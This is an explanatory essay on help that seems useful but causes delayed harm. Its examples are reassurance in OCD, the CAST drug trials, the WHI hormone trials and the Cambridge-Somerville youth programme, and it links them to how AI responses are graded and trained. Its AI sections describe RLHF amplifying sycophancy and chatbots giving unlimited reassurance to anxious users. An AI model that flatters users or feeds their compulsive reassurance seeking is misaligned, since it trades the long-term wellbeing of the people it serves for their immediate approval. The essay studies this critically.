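# Responses That Seem Helpful but Cause Harm Later, and How to Test for Them

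## How can a response help now and do harm later?

Delayed harm is an outcome that appears after someone has received and judged help, and that is worse than what would have happened without it. In many medical cases, patients welcomed a treatment and doctors trusted it, but a careful comparison later showed that it had made people sicker. Doctors call harm iatrogenic when the treatment itself causes it. The same problem now concerns AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which give advice, comfort and explanations to very large numbers of people. Developers train these systems partly on people's immediate verdicts, but an answer that pleases someone at first can leave them worse off a month later.

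Reassurance is an ordinary example, and psychologists have been studying it for about forty years.

### Reassurance and the return of doubt

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts that frighten or disgust them, and they repeat certain actions or mental routines, known as compulsions, to stop the distress. About one in 40 adults has OCD at some point in life, according to *Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues, 2026). For many people with OCD, one compulsion is asking questions such as "Did I lock the door?" or "Could I have hurt someone?" People with health anxiety, who read everyday bodily sensations as signs of serious disease, ask doctors and relatives similar questions. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) defines excessive reassurance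 seeking as turning to someone who seems to have the relevant information in order to feel more certain of being safe. Asking for support is different, because the person wants help coping with the distress rather than a judgment about the danger.

Almost everyone has occasional thoughts of, say, burglars, and most people shrug them off. In the clinical account, a person with OCD takes such a thought as a warning, becomes anxious, and asks whether the door is locked. A relative says it is, and within minutes the anxiety drops. That relief makes the person more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour grows stronger because it removes something unpleasant. The answer also ends the episode too early. Abramowitz and colleagues explain that the distress fades by itself even without a ritual such as asking, but someone who always performs the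 ritual never learns this. The next doubt comes back at full strength, and asking is the only remedy the person has seen work.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety about reassurance. All ten with OCD said it usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Both groups said the effect was short-lived. One patient with health anxiety would think of a new question for the doctor "as soon as I've come out of the consulting room".

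Interviews depend on memory, but Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997), in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, measured the same thing as it happened. They followed 50 patients at an English hospital whose doctor told them, after a camera examination of the stomach, that nothing was seriously wrong. Forty-nine said straight afterwards that they felt reassured, and the fiftieth gave no answer. The researchers had already used a health anxiety questionnaire to sort the patients into three groups. Worry fell at once in all three, but in the most anxious group it was back near its starting level within 24 hours and still there a year later.

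The evidence that reassurance does harm, rather than just wearing off, is weaker than the confident clinical advice suggests. Worry in Lucock's most anxious group returned to its earlier level but did not rise above it. The sample was small, the researchers chose some of the analysis after seeing the results, and every patient got the reassurance, so nobody knows how the same people would have felt without it. The idea that reassurance does harm goes back to Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), who tested it in single-case experiments on two patients in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*.

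Better support comes from trials of exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which patients face the feared situation and refrain from the compulsion. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 30 studies with 1,793 patients, in which the therapy beat placebo conditions by 0.97 standard deviations, a large effect, and beat active alternatives such as stress management by 0.37. This success fits the theory that compulsions keep the disorder going. But the therapy combines many things over 12 to 20 sessions, so the trials can't isolate what the reassuring answers contributed.

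Laboratory work on checking, which is closely related to asking for reassurance, comes closer to showing cause and effect. *OCD-like checking in the lab*, by van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, describes a task built by Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt in which volunteers repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, volunteers who kept checking the stove had less vivid memories of it, and less confidence in those memories, than volunteers who checked something else. Reassurance seeking may work differently, since Oxford doctoral research catalogued with *Therapists’ beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* tested whether poor memory confidence plays a role in it and did not find that it does.

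Some reassurance also lasts. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a literature overview, describes a study of people with chest pain. Those who had discussed the meaning of a normal test result before the test felt more reassured afterwards than a comparison group (42.0 against 35.8 on the study's scale), and the difference remained a month later. Refusing to answer can also do harm. Most patients in the 2017 interviews said that when someone withheld reassurance, they grew more afraid and either kept asking or found someone else to ask.

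There is therefore good evidence that reassurance relieves anxious patients only briefly. Repeated reassurance could plausibly leave them worse off than no reassurance, but nobody has shown this directly.

### What would have happened otherwise

Medical researchers distinguish between outcomes and surrogates. An outcome is what finally matters to the person, such as survival, recovery or skill. For Lucock's patients, it was whether they were still worried months later. A surrogate is an earlier or easier measure that researchers use in place of the outcome. Here the surrogate was whether patients said they felt reassured, and the doctor scored 49 out of 50 on it. Relying on a surrogate can have far worse results, as when drugs that steadied the heartbeat raised the death rate.

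The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the help. No one can observe this for someone who got the help, so researchers estimate it with a control group of people who didn't. The most reliable way to form a control group is a randomised trial, which assigns people to the help or to the control group by chance. Chance assignment matters because people who seek help differ from people who don't, often in ways that affect recovery.

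Without a comparison group, harmful help can look like a success. In an invented example, a hundred people get some form of help and 70 of them recover, but 80 would have recovered without it. The 70 felt bad, got help and felt better, and they will say so if asked. Of the 30 who did not recover, 20 would not have recovered anyway. The other ten have the same symptoms and treatment history as those 20, and they may well believe they would have been even worse off without the help. The person who provided it sees a 70% success rate and cannot tell which ten failures the help caused.

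The help must have harmed at least ten people. If it also rescued *b* people who would otherwise have stayed ill, it must have harmed 10 + *b* people for the totals to be 70 and 80. With these figures, *b* can be anything from 0 to 20, so the help may have harmed between 10 and 30 people. A randomised trial estimates the net loss of ten, but it does not show who was harmed or how many people were rescued.

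A trial also needs to be large enough. With 100 people in each group, a true difference between 70% and 80% would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only a little more than one time in three. Raising that to four times in five takes roughly 290 people per group. An individual doctor, teacher or user could not spot such a difference just by paying attention.

Natural recovery is one of two ordinary processes that make matters worse by producing improvement that the help gets credit for. Colds clear up, grief eases, and many bouts of low mood end by themselves. In the example, natural recovery accounts for all 80 recoveries that would have happened without help. OCD as a whole seldom goes away untreated, but a single surge of obsessional anxiety does subside. The person who asks for reassurance never finds this out, because they credit each answer with a calm that would have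 come anyway. In exposure therapy, the patient goes without the answer and can learn that the anxiety subsides on its own.

The other is regression to the mean. Most things that people seek help for go up and down, and people tend to seek help when they are at their worst. A very bad day is partly bad luck, so the next measurement will on average be closer to normal whatever anyone does. If *r* is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, and the spread of scores stays the same, the expected second score is

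average + *r* × (first score − average).

If an anxiety scale has an average score of 35 and a correlation of 0.6 between one test and the next, people who score 55 on the day they ask for help will average about 47 the next time, an eight-point improvement without treatment.

Regression to the mean can also help expose a possible harm. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) recorded consultations with 95 people whose cancer was in remission. Doctors offered some form of reassurance in 97% of the consultations, and anxiety fell afterwards but returned to its old level before the next appointment. The researchers then looked at doctors' unprompted remarks, such as "you look well". Among the most anxious patients, those who heard few such remarks became less anxious by the next appointment, as regression to the mean would predict, but those who heard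 many became more anxious. We would expect this pattern if reassurance does harm, and it is the most worrying result in this small literature. However, the doctors chose what to say to each patient. They did not make more of these remarks to the more anxious patients, which rules out one simple explanation, but they may have been responding to something the questionnaires did not measure. Establishing whether the remarks caused the rise in anxiety would require assigning them to patients at random.

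### Five ways harm escapes notice

Harm can escape notice because it comes later. Lucock and colleagues point out that a hospital specialist sees the patient's relief, which encourages the specialist to keep reassuring people, but may never see that patient again. The worry returned a day after the relief, and that delay was enough for the specialist to miss it.

Harm can also build up over many responses, none of which does measurable damage alone. The fortieth "yes, the door is locked" is identical to the first, and neither looks wrong when read by itself. Relatives get tired of answering, which puts some limit on how often they give this reassurance. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, note that a chatbot has no such limit, and that a user can have it regenerate an answer until the wording fits the doubt exactly.

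Help that is harmless in itself can displace something better. A person who gets enough comfort each evening to reach the next morning may put off treatment for years. When Halldorsson and Salkovskis asked about seeking support, seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not think of a time they had done it. They had always asked for reassurance instead. The interviews cannot show that seeking reassurance kept them from seeking support. If it did, someone checking only the reassuring answers would miss the harm, because the answers don't show the support the person never sought.

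Graders can easily miss rare harms because they read relatively few responses. If one response in 10,000 does serious damage, a grader who reads 500 has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Zaboski and colleagues estimate that AI chatbots receive hundreds of millions of queries a day, and at that rate of harm, every hundred million responses would include 10,000 harmful ones.

Finally, harm may show only in comparison with a control group. In the invented example, the harm need not be late, gradual or rare. Ten people in a hundred is a lot, and they might fail to recover within the week. But some people always fail to recover, so none of the ten cases looks unusual, and an observer can detect the harm only by comparing the two recovery figures, 70 and 80.

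These kinds of harm overlap a good deal. If the clinical account is right, reassurance harms people with OCD later, over many answers, and by displacing the experience of waiting out the anxiety. The distinctions are still useful because they call for different tests. Following users for longer will catch a late harm, but it won't catch one that shows up only in comparison with a control group.

### Who judges an AI response, and what they can see

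AI developers rely heavily on per-response judgment, in which a user, an expert or another model scores one response without knowing what happened afterward. An approval rating is the user's immediate verdict, such as a thumbs-up. Expert graders, such as doctors or programmers, score responses in their own field, often against a written checklist. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers also use model graders, which are language models that apply similar instructions to far more responses. A preference model is trained to predict which response people would prefer.

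Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into behaviour. In its standard form the developer takes a prompt, has the language model write two or more responses, and asks a person which is better. After many thousands of these comparisons the developer fits a preference model, which gives every response a score *s*. The fitting usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

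1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)),

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model, step by step, so that it produces responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Training can amplify a mild preference among raters. Suppose that people choose a soothing answer over a blunter one 60% of the time. The preference model will score the soothing answer about 0.4 points higher, and training will push towards it wherever the choice comes up. Depending on the size of the penalty, the finished model may give the soothing answer far more than 60% of the time. This is one suspected source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm or agree with the user when this is unwarranted.

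Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the labels are collected too early. They come from single sessions, which are easy to collect and train on, while regret, dependence or progress towards a goal may take days or weeks to appear. Even a developer who measured these outcomes would have to work out which of a user's many conversations had affected them. The paper reports no experiment, but the point about timing doesn't need one, because someone judging a single session can't see what happens after it.

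| Judge | What the judge can observe at the time | What lies outside that view |
|---|---|---|
| User giving an approval rating | The response, the user's own situation, and how the response feels | Whether the feeling will last; how things would have gone without the response |
| Person comparing two responses for RLHF | The prompt and both responses | Usually who asked, how often they had asked before, and what they did next |
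| Expert grader | The prompt and the response, which the expert can check against knowledge of the field | What this particular person did with the response |
| Model grader | The text and the grading instructions | Everything that happened outside the text |
| Preference model | The text, which it scores by patterns in earlier human choices | Any consequence that those earlier choices did not reflect |

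The expert's one real advantage is knowing how similar cases have gone. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have transmitted HIV. A clear, kind and accurate "no" would earn high marks from every judge in the table, and for most people who ask, it deserves them. An OCD specialist who could also see that the user had asked forty times that week would probably mark it down and prefer a reply that helped the user sit with the doubt. But the specialist would be making a prediction based on a theory about reassurance from people. Zaboski and colleagues report that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on.

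## How did doctors find that trusted drugs were harming patients?

In the 1980s, heart specialists also treated a very large number of people based on a prediction from theory, that drugs which suppressed extra heartbeats would keep heart attack survivors alive.

### Why extra heartbeats looked deadly

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and can damage the heart's electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the main pumping chambers contract too early, often without the person noticing. Doctors worried because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which chaotic electrical signals stop the heart from pumping. The person then dies within minutes unless a shock restores the heart's rhythm. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*,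 a research review, hospital doctors treated extra beats over the next two decades without evidence that this helped.

Doctors had sensible reasons for suppressing extra heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who had them frequently were more likely to die, and Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this link did not depend on how well the heart pumped. If extra beats lead to fibrillation, a drug that removes them should save lives. But the beats might instead be a sign of a badly scarred heart, and removing them would not heal the scars. A drug strong enough to eliminate them might also affect the heart in other ways. Doctors were using the count of extra beats as a surrogate for survival, and nobody had checked that reducing it helped patients live longer.

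Some experts had doubts at the time. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman. Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had promoted the theory, thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support and kept critics from pressing their doubts. Leefmann repeats this account without testing it. The FDA accepted a reduction in extra beats as sufficient, so companies could sell the drugs without a trial that counted deaths.

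Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening heart rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people with harmless-looking extra heartbeats. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the theory. In 1987, after a pilot study with 500 patients, CAST began enrolling people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder, and had mild symptoms or none.

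Patients first took the drugs openly, with no placebo, while doctors looked for one that worked. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could enter the randomised stage only if they tolerated the drug and it cut their extra heartbeats by at least 80%. Of the 2,309 patients who started, 1,727 (75%) qualified. The trial then randomly assigned each of them to the drug or a placebo.

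The researchers used this rule because they wanted to know whether suppressing extra beats saves lives, and patients whose extra beats continued on the drugs could not help answer that. The rule also favoured the drugs, because it excluded people in whom they failed or caused early problems. Before the randomised comparison began, doctors had already seen a drug suppress the extra beats of every patient in it, including those later given placebo.

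In April 1989 an independent monitoring board looked at the results and, to its surprise, found more deaths on the drugs. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The absolute difference is

56/730 − 22/725 = 0.0767 − 0.0303 = 0.0464,

or 4.6 deaths per 100 patients. Dividing 1 by 0.0464 gives about 22, so the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The death rate was 2.5 times as high as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, so even the most favourable figure in that range meant serious harm. The investigators stopped both drugs.

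The final report in 1991 added the last deaths and patients to the count. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, or one extra death per 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms (43 against 16), which the drugs were meant to prevent. Other heart deaths were also more common on the drugs (17 against 5), and many of them followed a new heart attack.

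The investigators could not explain why. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a current explanation, which is that flecainide slows electrical signals. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and excite tissue it has already passed through, which may start a lethal rhythm. The drug could therefore reduce a patient's everyday extra beats and still make a lethal rhythm more likely.

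That danger depends on the patient. Doctors still use flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, in people without serious heart damage. Karakasis and colleagues accept CAST's result for patients like those in the trial, but argue that doctors have wrongly extended it to nearly every kind of heart disease. Their evidence for wider use is mostly observational, and they call it too weak to change practice.

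### Why no doctor could have seen it

If a doctor had given encainide or flecainide to 22 patients like those in CAST for ten months, the drug would have killed one of them on average. But at CAST's death rates, the doctor would have had about an even chance of seeing no more than one death in total. A colleague who prescribed neither drug to 22 similar patients would have had about a one-in-seven chance of seeing two or more deaths, so the two doctors would often have reached the wrong conclusion by comparing their results.

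Each death was also easy to explain, because these patients had damaged hearts and doctors prescribed the drugs to prevent sudden death. When a patient died suddenly, the drug seemed only to have failed to prevent it. Most patients also did well. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, but doctors who prescribed the drugs had no placebo group to compare their patients with.

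Less serious events gave no warning either. In the final results, the drug and placebo groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances, so a doctor who asked careful questions at every visit would have heard much the same from both groups.

Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the companies saw no sign of this danger in their data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, over four times as many as took them in the preliminary results. They also found that the placebo group's rate of death from abnormal rhythms was unusually low, about the same as in earlier studies of heart attack survivors with no extra beats at all. One likely reason is that extra beats are easier to suppress in healthier hearts, so the entry rule had selected people with good prospects. Anyone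 who judged the treated patients by the death rate expected of heart attack survivors in general could have missed the harm, because these patients would have done much better than that without treatment.

Even national death statistics gave no clear reason to suspect the drugs. If all 200,000 users had run the same extra risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused about 9,300 deaths in ten months. That figure is too crude to be an estimate, since many users had other conditions. The journalist Thomas Moore nevertheless alleged in *Deadly Medicine* that the death toll was comparable to that of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) disputed this in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. They found that US coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no visible change when sales of the drugs rose or when they dropped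 by 75% after CAST. They concluded that the data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. That conclusion depends on the assumption that death rates would otherwise have followed a straight line, which is hard to know because heart treatment was changing during that decade.

### The third drug

CAST also tested a third drug, moricizine, which had not shown the same excess of deaths by 1989. The investigators continued with it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the design to enrol patients at higher risk, who might benefit more. They also added a placebo comparison to the opening weeks, when patients first tried the drug.

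That change revealed an early risk. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients who took moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The original design would have missed this because every patient took an active drug during the opening stage, leaving no control group for comparison. The investigators stopped CAST-II early. The longer stage showed no benefit that would justify the initial risk, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). That difference could easily be chance, so it is not strong evidence of continuing harm.

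### Hormone therapy and the heart

Many patients in CAST felt no different when their extra beats stopped, but women who take hormones at menopause often feel much better. More than half of women in menopause have symptoms such as hot flashes and night sweats. Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen the body no longer makes and is the most effective treatment for hot flashes. Women who still have a uterus usually take a progestogen as well, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus.

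By the 1990s, many doctors also prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease. They relied on observational studies, in which researchers follow people who make their own choices about treatment. In one of the largest, the Nurses' Health Study, women taking hormones had roughly 40% fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than women who had never taken them.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US research programme, tested this with randomised trials. One trial gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen with progestin, a synthetic progestogen, or a placebo. The investigators stopped it in 2002 after an average of 5.2 years. Their first report gave these yearly rates:

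| Outcome | Hormones, per 10,000 women | Placebo, per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or coronary death | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |
| Death from any cause | 52 | 53 |

The increase in coronary disease was barely larger than chance would readily explain, but the result was clearly incompatible with a 40% reduction. By the investigators' combined count of serious events, hormones harmed a net 19 women per 10,000 each year, or about one in 100 over the trial. A doctor would find this harm even harder to notice than the deaths in CAST, because these illnesses are common at that age and the hormones were also relieving women's hot flashes.

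A second WHI trial tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. It also ended early, in 2004, because of an increase in strokes. Oestrogen alone reduced hip fractures, had no clear effect on coronary disease and did not increase breast cancer. The results for the combined tablets therefore don't apply to every hormone treatment.

### The people who take their pills

Healthy-user bias is one explanation for the favourable observational studies. People who choose a preventive treatment and stick with it tend to be healthier already and to look after themselves in other ways, so they would do better than other people even if the treatment did nothing.

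The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that enrolled 8,341 men after heart attacks in the 1960s, tested drugs including clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reports that 18.2% of the men assigned to clofibrate died within five years, against 19.4% of those assigned to placebo, a difference small enough to be chance. But among the men assigned to clofibrate, only 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their medication died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. On those figures alone, the drug seemed to prevent almost ten deaths per 100 men who took it properly.

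The researchers then made the same comparison in the placebo group, where 15.1% of the men who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 28.2% of those who didn't. The gap was larger than for the real drug, although the placebo contained nothing that could protect the heart. Adjusting for 40 characteristics doctors had recorded at the start of the trial hardly changed the gap.

Later work has explained much of this. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reanalysed the placebo group using records from clinic visits every four months. After adjustment for changes in the men's health during the trial, estimates of the gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 percentage points. A natural reading is that men who were getting sicker stopped taking their pills. The estimates are very uncertain, with some confidence intervals reaching beyond ten points in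 either direction, but they suggest that researchers can correct for this kind of bias if they have detailed enough records, which observational studies often lack.

The same thing happened among women assigned to placebo in the WHI hormone trials. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites an analysis in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo pills had a 56% higher death rate than the others and twice the rate of hip fracture. It also cites research in which people who took their medication faithfully had fewer car and workplace accidents, which suggests that they are more careful in general. Women whom researchers record as current hormone users have, by definition, kept taking their pills.

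Bias of this sort probably doesn't fully explain the nurses' results. Comparing current users with women who have never taken hormones can also miss early harm, because a woman may start hormones and have a heart attack before the next questionnaire records her as a user. In 2008, Hernán and other researchers reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as though each woman had entered a trial when she started hormones, and most of the apparent protection disappeared. They attributed much of the remaining disagreement with the WHI to differences in length of follow-up and in how long after menopause women had started hormones.

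### Age, and what the warnings say now

Women in the WHI's combined-hormone trial were 63 on average when they joined, while women who take hormones for hot flashes usually start around 50. In 2007 the WHI investigators pooled their two trials and divided the women by time since menopause. Among women less than ten years past menopause, those on hormones had 24% fewer coronary events than those on placebo. Among women at least 20 years past menopause, those on hormones had 28% more. The reduction in the first group could have been due to chance, and the trials were not designed to compare these groups, but the trend across them was fairly strong. Hormones raised the risk of stroke no matter when women started them.

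The investigators continued to track deaths, and after 18 years, 27.1% of the women assigned to hormones in the two trials had died, compared with 27.6% of those assigned to placebo. The hormones in the combined trial did cause strokes, clots and breast cancers, but several years of hormones did not shorten women's lives on average.

Public warnings were slow to reflect these differences. After the 2002 results, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on hormone treatments for menopause. ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) reports that the warnings lasted more than 22 years and that JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor of medicine, told the Associated Press they discouraged patients and doctors from using the treatments. Some women with severe symptoms may have gone without effective help because of a risk that was much smaller for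 them, or that came from a different product.

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) asked manufacturers to remove heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings. It approved new labels for six products in February 2026 and three more in October. The FDA now states that randomised studies show fewer fractures and lower overall mortality in women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause, generally before 60. The WHI gives some support to the mortality claim, since deaths were about 30% lower among women aged 50 to 59 who took hormones during the trials. But that figure comes from a subgroup of women in trials that found no overall difference in deaths, so it deserves more caution than the FDA's wording suggests.

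The FDA is keeping heart disease and breast cancer in the main warnings section of the label, and oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Critics object to how the agency made the change. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) cites reports that the agency did not convene an advisory committee. It also cites Reshma Ramachandran of Yale School of Medicine, who warned that broad label changes could make potential harms less visible. She was particularly concerned about women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers, whose risks from treatment may be very different from those of a healthy 50-year-old with hot flashes.

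## Why did people approve of programmes that did not help or made them worse?

Hormone therapy did stop hot flashes, so the women who praised it for that were right. It is harder to explain why people praise a programme that brought them no measurable benefit or left them worse off. The best-documented case began in Massachusetts in the 1930s with a doctor who wanted to keep boys out of prison.

### A friend for every boy

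A study of men released from a Massachusetts reformatory found that about 80% offended again. Richard Clarke Cabot, a professor of medicine and social ethics at Harvard, concluded that help had to come before a boy got into trouble. He proposed "directed friendship", in which a paid counsellor befriended a boy and supported his family for years. Cabot also complained that people judged social work by the character and experience of whoever ran it, so he set up his own programme, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, as an experiment. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the first randomised experiment in criminology.

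Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police recommended boys from working-class districts. Cabot's committee took similar numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys, so that taking part would not mark anyone as a delinquent. Psychologists rated 650 boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and the father's occupation, and sorted them into 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Matching made the two groups alike on the measured characteristics, and the coin toss was meant to balance everything else.

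The programme started in June 1939, when the boys were between 5 and 13. Counsellors visited about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. They tutored boys in reading and arithmetic, took them on trips and advised their parents. According to the criminologist Joan McCord's account, excerpted in *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022), over half the boys were tutored, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. The control group got no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop 72 pairs in 1942, leaving 253 pairs, or 506 boys.

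The early results gave no sign that the counsellors had prevented crime. By 1948, 96 boys from the original treatment group and 92 from the control group had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 of the 253 remaining treated men had been convicted of a serious crime, against 95 of their 253 partners in the control group. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Thirty years later

McCord had worked on the 1956 follow-up and expected to find the benefits in a longer one. Between 1975 and 1979, she and her assistants found records for 494 of the 506 men, and most of the men also gave an interview or filled in a questionnaire. Her son Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who helped with the search, recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that the men's memories of the counsellors were "overwhelmingly positive". Some told an assistant, unprompted, that they would have gone to prison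 without the counsellors.

The records did not support this. McCord found that 42% of the treatment group and 32% of the control group had been convicted of a serious crime, been treated for alcoholism, had a serious mental illness, or died. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. Treated men also had less prestigious jobs and were more likely to find their work unsatisfying and to have stress-related conditions such as high blood pressure. McCord suspected a mistake and redid the whole analysis. After she got the same result, her son stopped mentoring a boy he was fond of.

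When a man said "I would have gone to prison", he was making a claim about what would have happened without the programme, which he could not know from memory. The best evidence was the life of his matched partner, whom he had no reason to know. He did know that a kind adult had visited him twice a month for years, and his gratitude may have been an accurate judgement of the counsellor. He may also have been polite because he was talking to someone who worked for the study.

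McCord considered several explanations for the harm. Boys may have come to depend on their counsellors and then struggled when the programme ended. Counsellors from more comfortable backgrounds may also have given the boys hopes they could not fulfil in a poor district, and McCord found some support for this in her data. She later gave more weight to the summer camps, where boys who were already getting into trouble spent long unsupervised hours together. When one boy describes breaking into a house and the others laugh, their laughter rewards him, a process criminologists call deviancy training. Boys who went to camp more than once later offended more than boys who went once.

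The counsellors decided which boys went to camp and may well have sent those who worried them most, which weakens the evidence that peer influence caused the harm. McCord and her co-authors acknowledged this weakness, though Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still reports support for peer influence as the cause. Sayre-McCord's statement that boys who stayed in the programme longer suffered more damage has a similar weakness, because the coin toss decided who got a counsellor but not for how long.

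### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Critics have found several weaknesses in the 1970s analysis. In her 1978 paper, McCord compared the two groups as wholes and ignored the pairs, and nobody now knows why. Twenty-six men were still missing at that point, and a paired analysis would have dropped their partners too. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane describe a reanalysis of the crime results designed to deal with this problem. The problem seems unlikely to explain much, though, because 12 of the missing men came from the treatment group and 14 from the control group, and McCord did use the pairs in a second paper in 1981.

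A bigger concern is that the groups differed before the programme began. According to Welsh and colleagues, the criminologist Denise Gottfredson checked 20 characteristics recorded beforehand and found that 19 slightly favoured the control group. For example, fathers were absent from 31% of the treated boys' homes and 23% of the control boys'. There were also exceptions to the coin toss. Forty boys automatically joined the group of a brother who had entered first, and the psychologists matched another eight boys only after the programme had begun.

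The best-known crime result should also be interpreted cautiously. Among men who had committed at least one crime, treated men were more likely to have committed two or more. But this comparison selects men by something that happened after the coin toss, so researchers can't count on the toss to have made the groups alike.

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) traced deaths among the men to the end of 2017, 72 years after the programme closed. By then 231 of the treated men and 215 of the controls had died. Among the 235 pairs in which the researchers could trace both men, the treated men's risk of death was 1.05 times that of the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. McCord had reported more deaths before age 35 in the treatment group, but the new analysis found no significant difference in deaths before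 40, or before any later five-year cut-off up to 65.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because 210 of the 235 control men had died and the survivors were between 84 and 92. Even if every treated man had died, the ratio would have been only 235/210, or 1.12. The timing of the deaths is more informative, and by that measure the treated men's death rate was about 18% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. That is compatible with no harm or a fair amount of it. Deaths are also a poor measure of drinking, mental illness or crime, which made up much of McCord's case.

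There is good evidence that five years of well-liked counselling did not keep boys out of trouble. The evidence that it harmed them is well known but only suggestive. Either way, the praise they gave it as men was not a reliable sign that it had worked.

### Talking it over after a trauma

Psychological debriefing is far shorter, usually a single session of one to three hours within a few days of a frightening event. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the most widely used form in the 1980s for emergency crews. Facilitators lead a group through seven phases, in which people describe what happened and how they reacted, and hear that such reactions are normal. It aims to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on edge. One theory of PTSD holds that people's misreadings of the event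 and its aftermath help keep the symptoms going, so correcting them early made sense.

Debriefing spread well beyond emergency crews, to burns patients, victims of violent crime, women who had given birth and people hurt in road accidents (Stileman and Jones, 2023, *Revisiting the debriefing debate*). Participants often valued it whether or not their symptoms changed. The paper cites a review for Public Health England of early support in high-risk jobs, mostly forms of debriefing. In 12 of the review's studies, the severity of symptoms did not change, but participants in half of those studies still rated the help as useful.

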